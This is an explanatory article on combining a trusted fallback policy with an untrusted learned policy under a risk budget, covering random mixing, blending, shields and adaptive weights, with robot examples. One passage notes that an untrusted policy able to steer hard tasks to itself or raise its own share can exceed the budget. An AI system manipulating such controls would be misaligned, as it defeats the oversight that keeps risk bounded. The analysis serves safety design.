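# Mixing trusted and untrusted policies to keep risk within a budget

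## What is a mix of trusted and untrusted actions?

Mixing trusted and untrusted policies is a way to use a capable but unproven decision system while keeping harm below a specified limit. An older system with a safety record shares the work, and a rule determines which system acts or how much each influences the action.

Suppose a delivery robot has two controllers. The slow one waits at every kerb until the road is empty, and its collision rate is known from years of logs to be low. The fast one is a neural network that learned from driving data. It crosses in shorter gaps and finishes a delivery in half the time, but nobody has run it long enough to know its collision rate. The operator has promised the city to stay under a certain number of collisions. Using only the slow controller would keep that promise but lose the extra speed, and using only the fast one might break the promise.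 A mix uses the fast controller for part of the driving, with the amount and the situations depending on the method.

More testing helps but does not remove the problem, because an operator can log many thousands of crossings without meeting a situation that makes the robot fail. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, compares delivery robots to self-driving cars that meet situations nobody has modelled in software or simulation. One Serve Robotics machine drove through the glass of a bus shelter.

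### Policies, losses and risk

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each situation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines it as a function from states to probability distributions over actions. For example, given a car 40 metres away and a green light, a policy for crossing the road might return "wait" with probability 0.9 and "cross" with probability 0.1. Control engineers call a policy a "controller".

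A loss is a number that measures the harm an action does. It can be a sum of money, or 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts the first kind into the second by counting any loss at or above a cutoff as a violation. Risk is the expected loss, R(π) = E[ℓ(X, A)], where X is the situation and A is the action that policy π picks in it. With a 0-or-1 loss, risk is the probability of a violation. If the fast controller hits something in 3 of every 10,000 crossings, its risk is 0.0003 per crossing. Risk is an average over the situations the robot meets, so the risk measured in quiet suburbs is a poor guide to the risk in a city centre in winter.

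We write π0 for the trusted policy and π1 for the untrusted one. A policy is trusted if the operator knows, or believes on good evidence, that its risk is within the limit. It can still cause harm. The slow controller, for example, has collisions, but few enough to stay within the limit. An untrusted policy is a new, learned or opaque one whose risk is unknown or too high for it to run alone.

How much suspicion "untrusted" implies varies between papers. In *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (2023), a paper on combining learned and robust policies, the word means only a lack of performance guarantees. *S3A* (2012), on the security of control systems, treats a complex controller as untrusted because nobody has verified it. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) assumes that a malicious adversary writes the bad advice. A guarantee that holds against this adversary also covers a policy that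 is merely unknown, but a guarantee for an unknown policy may fail against an adversary.

The fallback is the trusted action or policy that takes over when the untrusted one is not allowed to act. For the robot, it could simply be stopping at the kerb. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes recovery controllers, which take over in an emergency and hand control back as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which finish the job in a simpler and often less efficient way.

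The mixing weight λ is the share that goes to the untrusted policy, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A λ of 0.2 could describe two very different arrangements. The fast controller might make one delivery in five, or it might contribute a fifth of every steering command.

### What the budget limits

A risk budget, ε, is the largest risk the user accepts. It means little until the user also specifies which quantity it limits, because common choices can rank the same controllers very differently. For example, imaginary controller A scrapes something in 10% of deliveries and does €10 of damage each time, while imaginary controller B does damage in 1% of deliveries but does €100 of damage each time.

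| Quantity under the limit | Controller A | Controller B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss per delivery | €1 | €1 |
| Probability of any damage in a delivery | 10% | 1% |
| Expected total loss over 1,000 deliveries | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of deliveries | €10 | €20 |

The two controllers rank equally under a limit on expected loss, whether per delivery or in total. B ranks better by a factor of ten if the limit is on the probability of damage, but A ranks better if it is on the worst 5% of cases.

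Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that robotics has relied on the expected value mostly for mathematical convenience. They ask whether a passenger would be content to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. Limiting the worst possible outcome is no more practical, since a car that must never crash could never drive. A limit on the probability of a violation, which engineers call a chance constraint, suits yes-or-no events such as hitting an obstacle. But it ignores severity, so a loss far over the threshold counts the same as one just over it.

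An accident in Tallinn in October 2026 shows why severity matters even for a small, slow robot. According to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), a delivery robot entered a crossing against a red light, a bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell, with up to nine people hurt. A budget that counts incidents would treat this accident the same as a scraped bumper.

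The average over the worst few per cent of cases is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. An older measure, value at risk, gives only the loss at which those worst cases begin. At the 5% level, value at risk is €10 for controller A and zero for controller B, because B does no damage in 99% of deliveries. Majumdar and Pavone note that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

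Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about software agents in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, which considers agents built on language models that use tools over many steps. If a run usually does almost no harm but does a large amount C with small probability p, the expected harm is about p × C, which can look acceptable even when C is a disaster. They argue that tightening the limit on average harm enough to guard against the disaster also restricts ordinary runs that were never dangerous.

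Some users will not accept any chance of exceeding the limit. Wachi and colleagues list several formulations in which the policy must respect the limit with probability 1, either at each step or in total over an episode.

### Why the unit matters

A budget must also specify whether it applies to each action, each task or a whole deployment. Suppose each task carries a 1% risk of a violation and the tasks are independent. Over 100 tasks, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep the risk for the whole batch at 1%, an operator has to hold the risk for each task to about 0.01%.

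The gap is wider in real fleets. Starship Technologies, a delivery-robot company, has 2,700 robots that together make 100,000 road crossings a day, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. If the risk of collision were one in a million per crossing (an illustrative figure), one robot making about 37 crossings a day would have a collision every 74 years on average, while the fleet would have one every ten days. Commercial aviation includes the unit in its standard. Hobbs and colleagues report that an "extremely improbable" failure is one with a probability of one in a billion, which they relate to flight hours.

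The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, and a learned controller can easily violate that assumption. For example, a controller might have a single blind spot, such as low sun on wet asphalt, that makes it fail all 100 of a day's tasks on one day in a hundred and none on the other days. Each task still carries a 1% risk, and the expected number of violations is still one a day, but the chance of at least one violation on a given day falls to 1%. If the controller instead fails exactly one of each day's 100 tasks, the risk per task is the same but the chance of a violation each day is 100%.

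So a limit on the expected number of violations is a different budget from a limit on the chance of any violation, although the first implies the second. Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of at least one violation is never more than the expected number. Keeping the expected number over a run below 0.01 therefore also keeps the chance of any violation below 1%, with no assumption about independence. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, bases its costs on this relation and divides a whole-run limit δ equally among the T + 1 steps of a run, so that each step gets δ/(T + 1). The reverse implication fails, as the controller with the blind spot shows. It meets a 1% limit on the chance of any violation in a day but averages one violation a day.

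A method can also track how much of a whole run's budget remains. In *ProSh* (2025), a reinforcement learning method, each state includes the expected cost that the agent is still allowed to incur. Pan and colleagues subtract the cost of each step from one budget for the entire workflow, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones.

### Five ways to combine two policies

Researchers have combined trusted and untrusted policies in five main ways.

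- A random choice: before each task, or each action, a weighted coin hands control to the untrusted policy with probability λ. *Online Multi-Class Selection with Group Fairness Guarantee* (2025) combines a robust algorithm with untrusted machine-learned advice in this way.
- An average: both policies propose an action and the system carries out a blend, (1 − λ) times the trusted proposal plus λ times the untrusted one. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (2022) examines this blend for controllers, and where policies score their options the system can average the scores.
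- A cap on departure: the untrusted policy may make an action more probable than the trusted policy does, but only up to a fixed multiple β, the ratio cap. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose the cap from past data.
- A case-by-case switch: a score estimates how much risk the fallback would save in the present situation, and the fallback takes over when the score reaches a threshold. Joshi and colleagues contrast this with "score-blind random mixing", which spends the fallback on easy and hard cases alike.
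- A veto with a fallback: a component called a shield checks each action that the untrusted policy proposes and replaces any it cannot show to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) pairs a learned policy with a backup policy for this purpose.

Random choice and averaging are easy to confuse because the same formula describes both. Suppose the slow controller drives at 2 km/h, the fast one drives at 6 km/h, and λ = 0.5. If the robot chooses between them at random, it makes half its deliveries at 2 km/h and half at 6 km/h. If it averages their speeds, it always drives at 4 km/h, which gives the same mean speed, but neither controller has a record at 4 km/h. However, averaging the two policies' probabilities for each action and then drawing one action from the result is equivalent to choosing between the policies at random.

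The cap limits the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an action is under one policy than under another. Suppose that in a four-second gap the slow controller crosses 2% of the time and the fast one 60%, a ratio of 30. A cap of β = 5 would let the combined policy cross at most 10% of the time in such a gap.

A switch and a shield both end in a fallback, but they require different evidence. The switch relies on an estimate of risk and allows some violations, up to ε. A shield needs evidence that each action is safe, usually from a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, but it doesn't need to know how the untrusted policy works inside. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), for instance, the shield filters actions from outside the policy, and the designer may choose any learning algorithm.

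### Where the idea comes from

Engineers and theorists arrived at these arrangements separately. In control engineering, the best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. Hobbs and colleagues, who call the general approach run time assurance, describe it as "independently reinvented" in a wide variety of areas. Reinforcement learning researchers needed a way to stop a system that learns by trial and error from doing harm while it was still learning. Researchers on online algorithms, which must decide before the whole input has arrived, wanted to benefit from good predictions without losing too much to bad ones. Statisticians arrived at the approach by using calibration data, which are past cases with known losses, held back to set a threshold.

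Different research areas still use different terms, and "baseline" is the most confusing. In the Simplex paper, the baseline controller is the certified one that takes over when something goes wrong. Joshi and colleagues instead use "baseline policy", with the symbol π0, for the existing policy whose risk may be too high. Hobbs and colleagues list "baseline controller" among the names engineers have given to the unverified primary controller.

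## What does choosing between policies at random guarantee?

Choosing one policy at random for a whole task guarantees that the risk of the mix is the average of the two policies' risks, weighted by the probability of choosing each. Choosing again at every step does not guarantee this, and two policies that never fail alone can fail when mixed this way.

### One flip per task

Suppose the operator flips a weighted coin before each delivery. With probability λ the fast controller drives the whole way, and with probability 1 − λ the slow one does. Let r0 be the trusted policy's risk per task and r1 the untrusted policy's. A violation can happen in two ways. Either the coin picks the trusted policy and it fails, with probability (1 − λ)r0, or the coin picks the untrusted policy and it fails, with probability λr1. The risk per task is therefore

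R(λ) = (1 − λ)r0 + λr1.

The same formula holds for any expected loss, including a financial one, and it requires no knowledge of how either policy works. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) explains why. When one policy runs from start to finish, the probability of each state and action under the mix is the weighted average of its probabilities under the separate policies. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows that, for agents that see only part of their surroundings, the value of a mix is likewise the weighted sum of the separate policies' values.

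Setting R(λ) equal to the budget ε and solving gives the largest weight the operator can allow:

λ = (ε − r0) / (r1 − r0).

The numerator is the part of the risk budget that the trusted policy leaves unused, and the denominator is the extra risk from giving a task to the untrusted policy instead. If r1 is already below ε, there is no need to randomize, and if r0 is above ε, no weight will keep the risk within the budget.

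Suppose the trusted policy has a risk of 0.1% per task and the budget is 1% per task. If the operator knows that the untrusted policy's risk is 5%, the largest weight it can be given is 0.9/4.9, or about 18%. If the operator knows nothing about the untrusted policy and must assume that it always fails, the largest weight is 0.9/99.9, or about 0.9%. The fast controller halves the delivery time, so a weight of 18% cuts the average time by about 9%, while a weight of 0.9% cuts it by less than half a per cent.

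In practice both risks, r0 and r1, are estimates. The largest allowed weight falls when either rises, so an operator who puts upper limits on both into the formula gets a weight that is, if anything, too small. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a learning system that starts with a known safe policy. Its EpsMix algorithm takes a pessimistic estimate of each policy's value and picks the weight at which the weighted average of the two just meets the threshold.

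### One flip per step

The coin flip can instead decide which policy acts at each step. Li and colleagues call this a step mixture, as opposed to an episodic mixture, in which one policy keeps control for the whole task. Even when the untrusted policy takes the same share of actions in both, an episodic mixture concentrates those actions in a few tasks, while a step mixture spreads them over nearly all tasks.

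Choosing a policy at every step scatters untrusted actions across many tasks, which is very dangerous if a single one could be catastrophic. If each step independently uses the untrusted policy with probability λ, the chance of at least one untrusted action in T steps is 1 − (1 − λ)^T. For T = 100 and a risk budget of 1% per task, λ can be at most about 0.01%, even if the trusted policy has no risk of its own. Choosing once per task would allow a weight of 1% under the same assumptions. An operator who applied the 18% from the previous example at every step would let the untrusted policy act at least once in almost every task.

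That calculation assumes the worst about every untrusted action. A milder assumption is that each policy has a constant chance of failing per step, regardless of which policy acted before. A policy that fails in 5% of 100-step tasks then fails in about 0.05% of steps. Using the untrusted policy with 18% probability at each step gives a risk of about 1.02% per task, almost the same as choosing one policy at random for the whole task. But the danger of an action often depends on which policy took the earlier ones, and then this estimate does not hold.

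Imagine that the robot leaves its depot by a left or a right ramp, and then turns left or right at the bottom. Left-left and right-right both reach the street. Either of the mixed sequences takes it over the edge of a loading dock. The trusted policy always goes left and the untrusted one always goes right, so both have zero risk. With one flip per task the mix has zero risk too, at any weight. With a flip at each step, the robot goes left then right with probability (1 − λ)λ, and right then left with the same probability, so it fails with probability

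2λ(1 − λ).

At λ = 1% the robot fails nearly 2% of the time, twice the budget, and at λ = 50% it fails half the time. The failure rate rises with the length of the task. If 100 steps all had to match, λ = 1% would give a failure rate of about 63%. The worst-case formula gives the same figure, although here the untrusted policy is perfectly safe when it works alone.

The trusted policy's record helps little because it covers only the situations that policy reaches, which have never included the bottom of the right-hand ramp. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves that, in a restricted class of problems, mixing optimal policies at every step does not reduce the long-run average reward. The ramps fall outside that class because neither policy, run alone, ever visits the other's ramp.

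Per-step mixing can also be better than either policy. Zaki, Mohan and colleagues (2022), in *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with one server and two queues. Each queue receives 0.49 packets per time slot on average, and the server can clear one packet per slot. One controller nearly always serves the first queue and the other nearly always serves the second, so under either of them one queue grows without limit. Flipping a fair coin in every slot to choose the controller gives each queue service half the time. Each queue can then clear 0.5 packets per slot on average, just above the 0.49 arriving, so neither grows without limit. A single flip for the whole run would fail because either controller would let one queue keep growing.

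A policy that mixes two others at each step can be riskier than both or safer than both. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that expected reward need not be a concave function of the action probabilities. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) points out a practical consequence. Some training methods produce a set of policies with a performance guarantee that holds when one is drawn at random at the start of each episode, but the guarantee is lost if the policies are averaged into one.

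How often the coin is flipped also matters. Lagasquie (2016), in *A note on simple randomly switched linear systems*, builds a process that switches at random between two systems, each stable on its own, and that diverges at some switching rates. *Sensitivity to switching rates in stochastically switched ODEs* (2013) shows for a similar class that the separate systems determine stability when switching is slow and their average determines it when switching is fast. As the rate increases between these extremes, the process can change from stable to unstable and back several times. An operator who tests a mix at one flip per second therefore can't assume that the results hold at ten flips per second.

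### Conservative policy iteration

Per-step mixing does come with a guarantee if the weight is small enough. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for a method they named conservative policy iteration. They wanted to improve a policy whose effects they could only estimate. The usual approach replaced the whole policy with one that took the apparently best action everywhere, and errors in the estimates could make the replacement much worse than the original. They changed the policy only part of the way. In the notation used here, with the current policy as π0 and the proposed one as π1, their update is

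π_mix(a | s) = (1 − λ)π0(a | s) + λπ1(a | s),

which is a coin flip at every step.

The guarantee depends on a quantity called the advantage. The advantage of an action is how much better the outcome is if the agent takes that action once and then goes back to following π0, compared with following π0 all along. Let A be the average advantage of π1's actions over the states that π0 visits. Let M be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π1's actions have in any single state. Future rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. If η is the discounted average reward per step, then

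η(π_mix) − η(π0) ≥ λ/(1 − γ) × [A − 2λγM / (1 − γ(1 − λ))].

This expands to a gain proportional to λ minus a penalty that is roughly proportional to λ² when λ is small. The table shows the calculation for a made-up example with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, A = 0.02 and M = 0.1.

| Weight λ | Linear gain | Penalty | Guaranteed change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | +0.0006 |
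| 1% | 0.0020 | 0.0017 | +0.0003 |
| 2% | 0.0040 | 0.0061 | −0.0021 |
| 10% | 0.020 | 0.095 | −0.075 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 1.80 | −1.60 |

The theorem guarantees improvement only at weights below about 1.2%. At a weight of 100%, the bound allows the reward to fall by 1.6, which is useless because a reward between 0 and 1 cannot fall by more than 1. The mix might still do well at that weight, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Kakade and Langford state that there is a two-state example in which the bound is exact for every weight, so it is not always loose.

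The proof shows why a small mixing weight λ is safer. At each step, the untrusted policy acts with probability λ. If it has not yet acted in this run, the trusted policy could have reached the current state by itself, so the measured advantage A applies. A counts everything that happens after the trusted policy takes over again, so it already includes the consequences of a single untrusted action. It does not cover an untrusted action in a state that an earlier untrusted action helped bring about. By step t, the probability of an earlier untrusted action is 1 − (1 − λ)^t, or roughly λt, and multiplying by λ for the current action gives a term in λ². Halving a small λ therefore halves the measured effect but cuts the unmeasured part to about a quarter.

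The two ramps fit the same pattern. Their failure probability, 2λ(1 − λ), equals 2λ − 2λ². The linear part comes from single untrusted actions, because one right turn among left turns always ends in a fall. The quadratic part is negative because two untrusted actions in a row are safe. An operator who tested the untrusted policy on whole tasks would measure r1 = 0 and see no danger. To find the danger of per-step mixing, the operator would have to measure the advantage instead, by letting the untrusted policy take one action and having the trusted policy finish the task, preferably in simulation.

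The theorem also limits risk if the reward is 1 minus the loss. Suppose the trusted policy has a discounted average loss of 0.1% per step, the budget is 1% per step, and γ and M are as in the table. Suppose also that in familiar states the untrusted policy's actions are on average no worse than the trusted policy's, so A = 0. The added risk then stays within the remaining 0.9 percentage points if the untrusted policy's weight is at most about 2.5%. This calculation needs a value for M, which is a maximum over every state, including states that neither policy has visited in testing. If the operator doesn't have that value, they have to assume the largest possible one.

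Kakade and Langford set their step size this way. For a maximum reward of R, they use λ = (1 − γ)A/(4R), which guarantees an improvement of at least A²/(8R). With the values in the table, the weight is 0.05% and the guaranteed gain is 0.00005. Their algorithm estimates A from sample runs, takes a step if the estimate is large enough, and otherwise stops. It assumes that the agent can restart from states the designer chooses, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible on a street.

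The method is used less than its theory might suggest. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this is because each update adds another policy to the mix, and the system has to store them all. Another obstacle, according to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), was that versions using approximate value functions, which large problems require, had not kept the guarantee of improvement at each step.

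Its main idea survived in trust-region methods, which limit how far each update can move a policy from the one that collected the data. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) explicitly limits the divergence between the two policies. The later methods PPO and GRPO, which are common in training language models, approximate that limit by clipping the likelihood ratio. The original theory guarantees very little in long tasks. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate the classical bound on the error for a response of 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. With a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the bound is 1,677, although the largest possible reward is 1. Their own tighter bounds lower it to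 8.2, which is still too high to guarantee anything.

### What an average leaves out

A limit on average risk allows rare disasters. In the example with a weight of 0.9%, the operator assumed that the untrusted policy always fails. A fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries a day could hand about nine of them to that policy and still be within its budget. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the mix produced by their per-task coin meets the threshold in expectation, but the policy that the coin selects may fall below it.

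The averaging rule also fails for measures of the worst cases, such as CVaR. Suppose the trusted policy does no damage, the untrusted one does €100 of damage in every delivery, and λ = 5%. The expected loss is €5 per delivery. But the worst 5% of deliveries are exactly the ones the untrusted policy made, so the average loss among them, which is the CVaR at the 5% level, is €100. That is the same as if the untrusted policy had made every delivery, so choosing at random doesn't help someone whose budget limits CVaR at that level.

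The linear formula also requires the coin to be independent of the tasks. The term λr1 is correct only if the tasks that go to the untrusted policy are, on average, as hard as the others. Suppose one delivery in twenty is hard, the untrusted policy fails on exactly those, and something steers all of them to it while its overall share stays at 18%. The risk is then about 5% per task, although the formula gives 1%. The coin can lose its independence without any bad intent, for example if the fast controller can decline a delivery and trigger a new flip, or if it gets more of the evening shifts.

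The pessimistic weight, λ = ε − r0 (0.9% in the example), is more robust because it keeps the total risk within the budget even if the untrusted policy receives the worst possible selection of tasks and fails at every one. Those failures would add at most 0.9 percentage points to the trusted policy's 0.1%. The untrusted policy must still be unable to increase its own share, so the random draw has to happen somewhere it cannot reach. Its tasks must also not make later ones more dangerous. For example, a robot that comes back with a damaged brake raises the risk of the next delivery, even if the slow controller is driving.

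## Can averaging two safe policies be unsafe?

Averaging two safe policies can be unsafe because the result is an action that neither policy would take. Suppose two drivers approach an obstacle in the middle of a wide road. One steers left, the other right, and both get past. A car that follows the average of their steering drives straight into the obstacle.

Suppose one driver passes one metre to the left of the obstacle's centre, the other passes one metre to the right, and the car crashes if it comes within half a metre of the centre. Averaging their paths with weight λ on the right-hand driver puts the car 2λ − 1 metres to the right of the centre, so it crashes at any weight between 25% and 75%. Choosing one driver at random for the whole manoeuvre doesn't cause a crash at any weight.

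Averaging two actions can be safer than choosing between them at random when the loss is convex, meaning that an action between two others never does more harm than the weighted average of the harm those two do. In an empty corridor, for example, the loss might be the car's squared distance in metres from the centre line. Driving one metre to the left or one metre to the right has a loss of 1, so a random choice between them also has a loss of 1. Averaging the two positions puts the car on the centre line, where the loss is 0. The obstacle makes the loss non-convex because the loss goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 as the car's path moves from left to right.

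### Shared control

Roboticists have debated averaging for years in shared control, where a person and a machine steer the same wheelchair, car or robot arm. The standard method, called linear blending, averages the two commands. Dragan and Srinivasa set out a general form of it in 2013 and argued that it described a wide range of earlier systems. Blending is still in use, for example in *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for teaching robots by demonstration. Whenever the demonstrator intervenes, the robot carries out a blend of the demonstrator's action and its own, then trains on that blend.

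*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) raises the main objection, which is that the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. Suppose a wheelchair's planner finds that the best route goes to the right of an obstacle, while the user is steering along a safe route to the left. With roughly equal weights, the wheelchair hits the obstacle. A large weight on the planner overrides the user's good decision, and a large weight on the user leaves them without help. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) makes the general point that a blended action may be worse than following either policy.

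Trautman would keep several possible routes open until the system has taken the user's intention into account. For example, a wheelchair's planner might score the right-hand route 0.6 and a left-hand route 0.4. The system then multiplies each score by a factor that shrinks with the route's distance from the user's path. If the factor is 0.14 for the right and 0.98 for the left, the final scores are 0.08 and 0.39, so the wheelchair takes the left-hand route, which the planner has already found to be safe.

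Trautman proves that if the models of the user and the machine each have a single peak, linear blending is optimal on a combined measure of safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. If either model has several peaks, blending is in general suboptimal. Suboptimal is a weaker claim than unsafe, and Trautman ran no experiments. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), many later probabilistic methods also model the user's intention with a single peak, as a bell curve centred on the current input.

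The blending weight need not be constant. A system could give one side full control near an obstacle and blend only in open space. But *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) describes choosing the weight as usually the challenging part, since the right weight depends on the task, the user's skill and intention, and how uncertain the robot's own policy is.

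### Two stable controllers with an unstable average

Even if every averaged action looks harmless at the time, the effects can build up over many steps. Control engineers study this with a state, a list of numbers that describes how far the system is from where it should be, such as a delivery robot's sideways error and heading error. A linear controller makes each command a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. In the simplest models, the next state is then a matrix F times the current one, and the controller is stabilizing if repeated multiplication by F shrinks every state to zero.

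Let the trusted and untrusted controllers produce these matrices:

F0 = [[0, 4], [0, 0]] and F1 = [[0, 0], [4, 0]].

The trusted controller turns a state (x, y) into (4y, 0) and then into (0, 0). The untrusted one turns it into (0, 4x) and then into (0, 0). Both remove any error in two steps. Averaging them with equal weights gives a controller with the matrix [[0, 2], [2, 0]], which turns (x, y) into (2y, 2x). The error doubles at every step, so an error of one centimetre in each coordinate grows to more than ten metres in ten steps.

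Each controller magnifies one error and removes the other. When a controller works alone, the magnified error moves into the position that the controller clears at the next step. The average of the two controllers doesn't fully remove either error, so each error keeps contributing to the other.

The average of these two controllers is unstable when the untrusted one has any weight between about 6.7% and 93.3%. A smaller weight would keep this average stable, but a small weight doesn't guarantee stability for other pairs. If the 4 in the untrusted controller's matrix were 26, that controller would still remove every error in two steps by itself, but giving it a weight of 1% would make the average unstable.

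*Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, a 2022 paper by Tongxin Li, Ruixiao Yang and colleagues, proves that for any weight strictly between 0 and 1, and almost any linear controller, there is a second linear controller that stabilizes the system on its own but makes the weighted average unstable. The exceptions are controllers that shrink every part of the state by the same factor. Averaging with such a controller is always safe in a linear system, because it only moves the other controller's growth rates towards that factor.

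The theorem assumes at least two state variables and as many independent controls as state variables, which gives the second controller wide freedom. Many machines have fewer controls. The theorem also concerns a controller chosen to destabilize the mix, so it doesn't show how often a learned controller would do so by accident. But it does show that if an operator knows only that the untrusted policy is stable by itself, no fixed weight guarantees that the mix will be stable.

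One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to require that the two policies never differ by more than a set amount. Other researchers had earlier proved stability under that condition. Li, Yang and colleagues object that policies can behave very differently when the state is far from its target, and that combining two similar policies brings little benefit.

### A weight that only falls

Their own solution lets the weight change during the run, but only downwards. The trusted policy is a linear controller that they derive from a rough model of the system, and the untrusted policy is a black box, usually a neural network.

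1. The weight starts at 1, so the untrusted policy has full control.
2. At each step the method calculates a candidate weight from what has happened so far. It compares the errors of the rough model with the corrections that the untrusted policy has been making to the trusted policy's actions. If the errors justify the corrections, the candidate is close to 1, and if they are unrelated, it is close to 0.
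3. The new weight is either the candidate or the old weight minus a fixed step, whichever is lower. It drops to zero if the candidate is zero or negative, or if the old weight is no larger than the step.
4. The system carries out the weighted average of the two proposed actions.

The untrusted policy's weight falls until the state reaches its target or the trusted policy has full control. If the weight falls by 0.01 at each step, this takes at most 100 steps. The untrusted policy therefore has only a limited time to push the system away from its target.

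The guarantee also requires the rough model to be good enough. Let L measure how strongly the part of the system that the model leaves out responds to changes in the state and the action. Suppose that, in the model, the trusted controller shrinks any error to at most cρ^t times its original size after t steps, and that k is the size of its largest response to a unit error. The condition is

L < (1 − ρ) / (c(1 + k)).

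With ρ = 0.8, c = 2 and k = 1, for example, L must be below 0.05. If t0 is the step at which the weight reaches zero or the state reaches its target, the error after t steps is then at most a constant times

(m/q)^t0 × q^t,

where q = ρ + cL(1 + k), which is below 1 under the condition, and m is larger when the untrusted policy is worse. Since q^t shrinks to zero, the system eventually settles.

But the error can grow large before it shrinks. If L = 0.025 in the example, q is 0.9. Suppose m is 1.8 and the untrusted policy keeps some weight for ten steps. Ignoring the constant, the bound allows the error to grow to about 357 times its original size and take 66 steps in total to return to that size. During that time, a robot could drift into traffic and cause a collision while still meeting the stability guarantee, so stability alone does not keep the probability of a violation within a budget.

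### Good advice and bad advice

Researchers who study untrusted advice judge a method by its consistency, which is how close it comes to the best possible result when the advice is good, and its robustness, which is how much it can lose when the advice is bad. Trusting the advice more usually improves consistency and worsens robustness.

Suppose the trusted policy's cost is always twice the optimum, while the untrusted policy's cost equals the optimum when its advice is good and is ten times the optimum when its advice is bad. If the cost is convex and no decision affects a later one, an average that puts weight λ on the untrusted policy has a cost of at most 2 − λ times the optimum with good advice and 2 + 8λ times with bad advice. Those limits are 1.8 and 3.6 at a weight of 20%, and 1.2 and 8.4 at 80%. If the advice can be arbitrarily bad, no fixed weight above zero gives any robustness.

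The adaptive method has a similar trade-off. Li, Yang and colleagues compare its total cost with that of an ideal controller that knows in advance everything the model leaves out. If λ is the weight at which the method finally settles, the ratio of the two costs is at most

(1 − λ)C + O(1/(1 − ae)) + O(L‖x0‖).

C is a limit that comes from the trusted controller, and a is a constant that depends on the system. The error e is how far the untrusted policy's actions can be from the ideal ones, relative to the size of the state, and ‖x0‖ is the size of the initial state. The O notation omits constant factors. A higher final weight reduces the first term, but the weight falls at every step until the state reaches its target, so it stays high only if it falls slowly. A slower fall gives the untrusted policy more time and weakens the stability bound.

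The cost bound holds only if e and L are small enough. As e approaches 1/a, the bound's second term grows without limit, and beyond that point there is no bound on the cost. The system still settles if the stability condition holds, but the cost may be enormous. For linear systems, an earlier method with a similar weight has a cost bound that holds however wrong the predictions are.

### Tests of the falling weight

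The first of the 2022 paper's two tests is CartPole, a standard simulation in which a controller pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. The untrusted policies were four neural networks trained in advance by different methods. The trusted controller used a model in which the cart and pole had twice their true masses. When the pole started at a large angle, two of the four networks became unstable on their own, while the adaptive method kept the pole up. The instability theorem does not cover this task, which has four state variables and only one control.

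The second test simulated five electric-car charging stations, using records from a real garage. It used a neural network trained on data from May to August 2019 and tested it on three later periods, during which the pandemic changed when people charged their cars. The reward combined energy delivered, electricity cost and penalties for unfinished charging.

| Test period | Learned policy alone | Adaptive method | Difference |
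| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September to December 2019 | 1601.9 | 1489.3 | −7% |
| February to May 2020 | 765.7 | 839.7 | +10% |
| May to August 2021 | 1540.3 | 1951.2 | +27% |

The adaptive method traded some consistency for robustness, losing a little while the learned policy's training data was still representative and gaining much more after charging habits had changed. However, the comparison doesn't include the trusted controller on its own, so we can't tell how much of the 27% came from combining the policies and how much from using the trusted one more. The reward also measures how well the stations worked, so these figures are weak evidence about the probability of serious harm.

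### A different weight for each state

A single weight that falls over time applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar situations. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) gives each state its own weight, λ(s). In its method, RL-AR, the weight starts near zero in every state and can rise as the untrusted policy learns.

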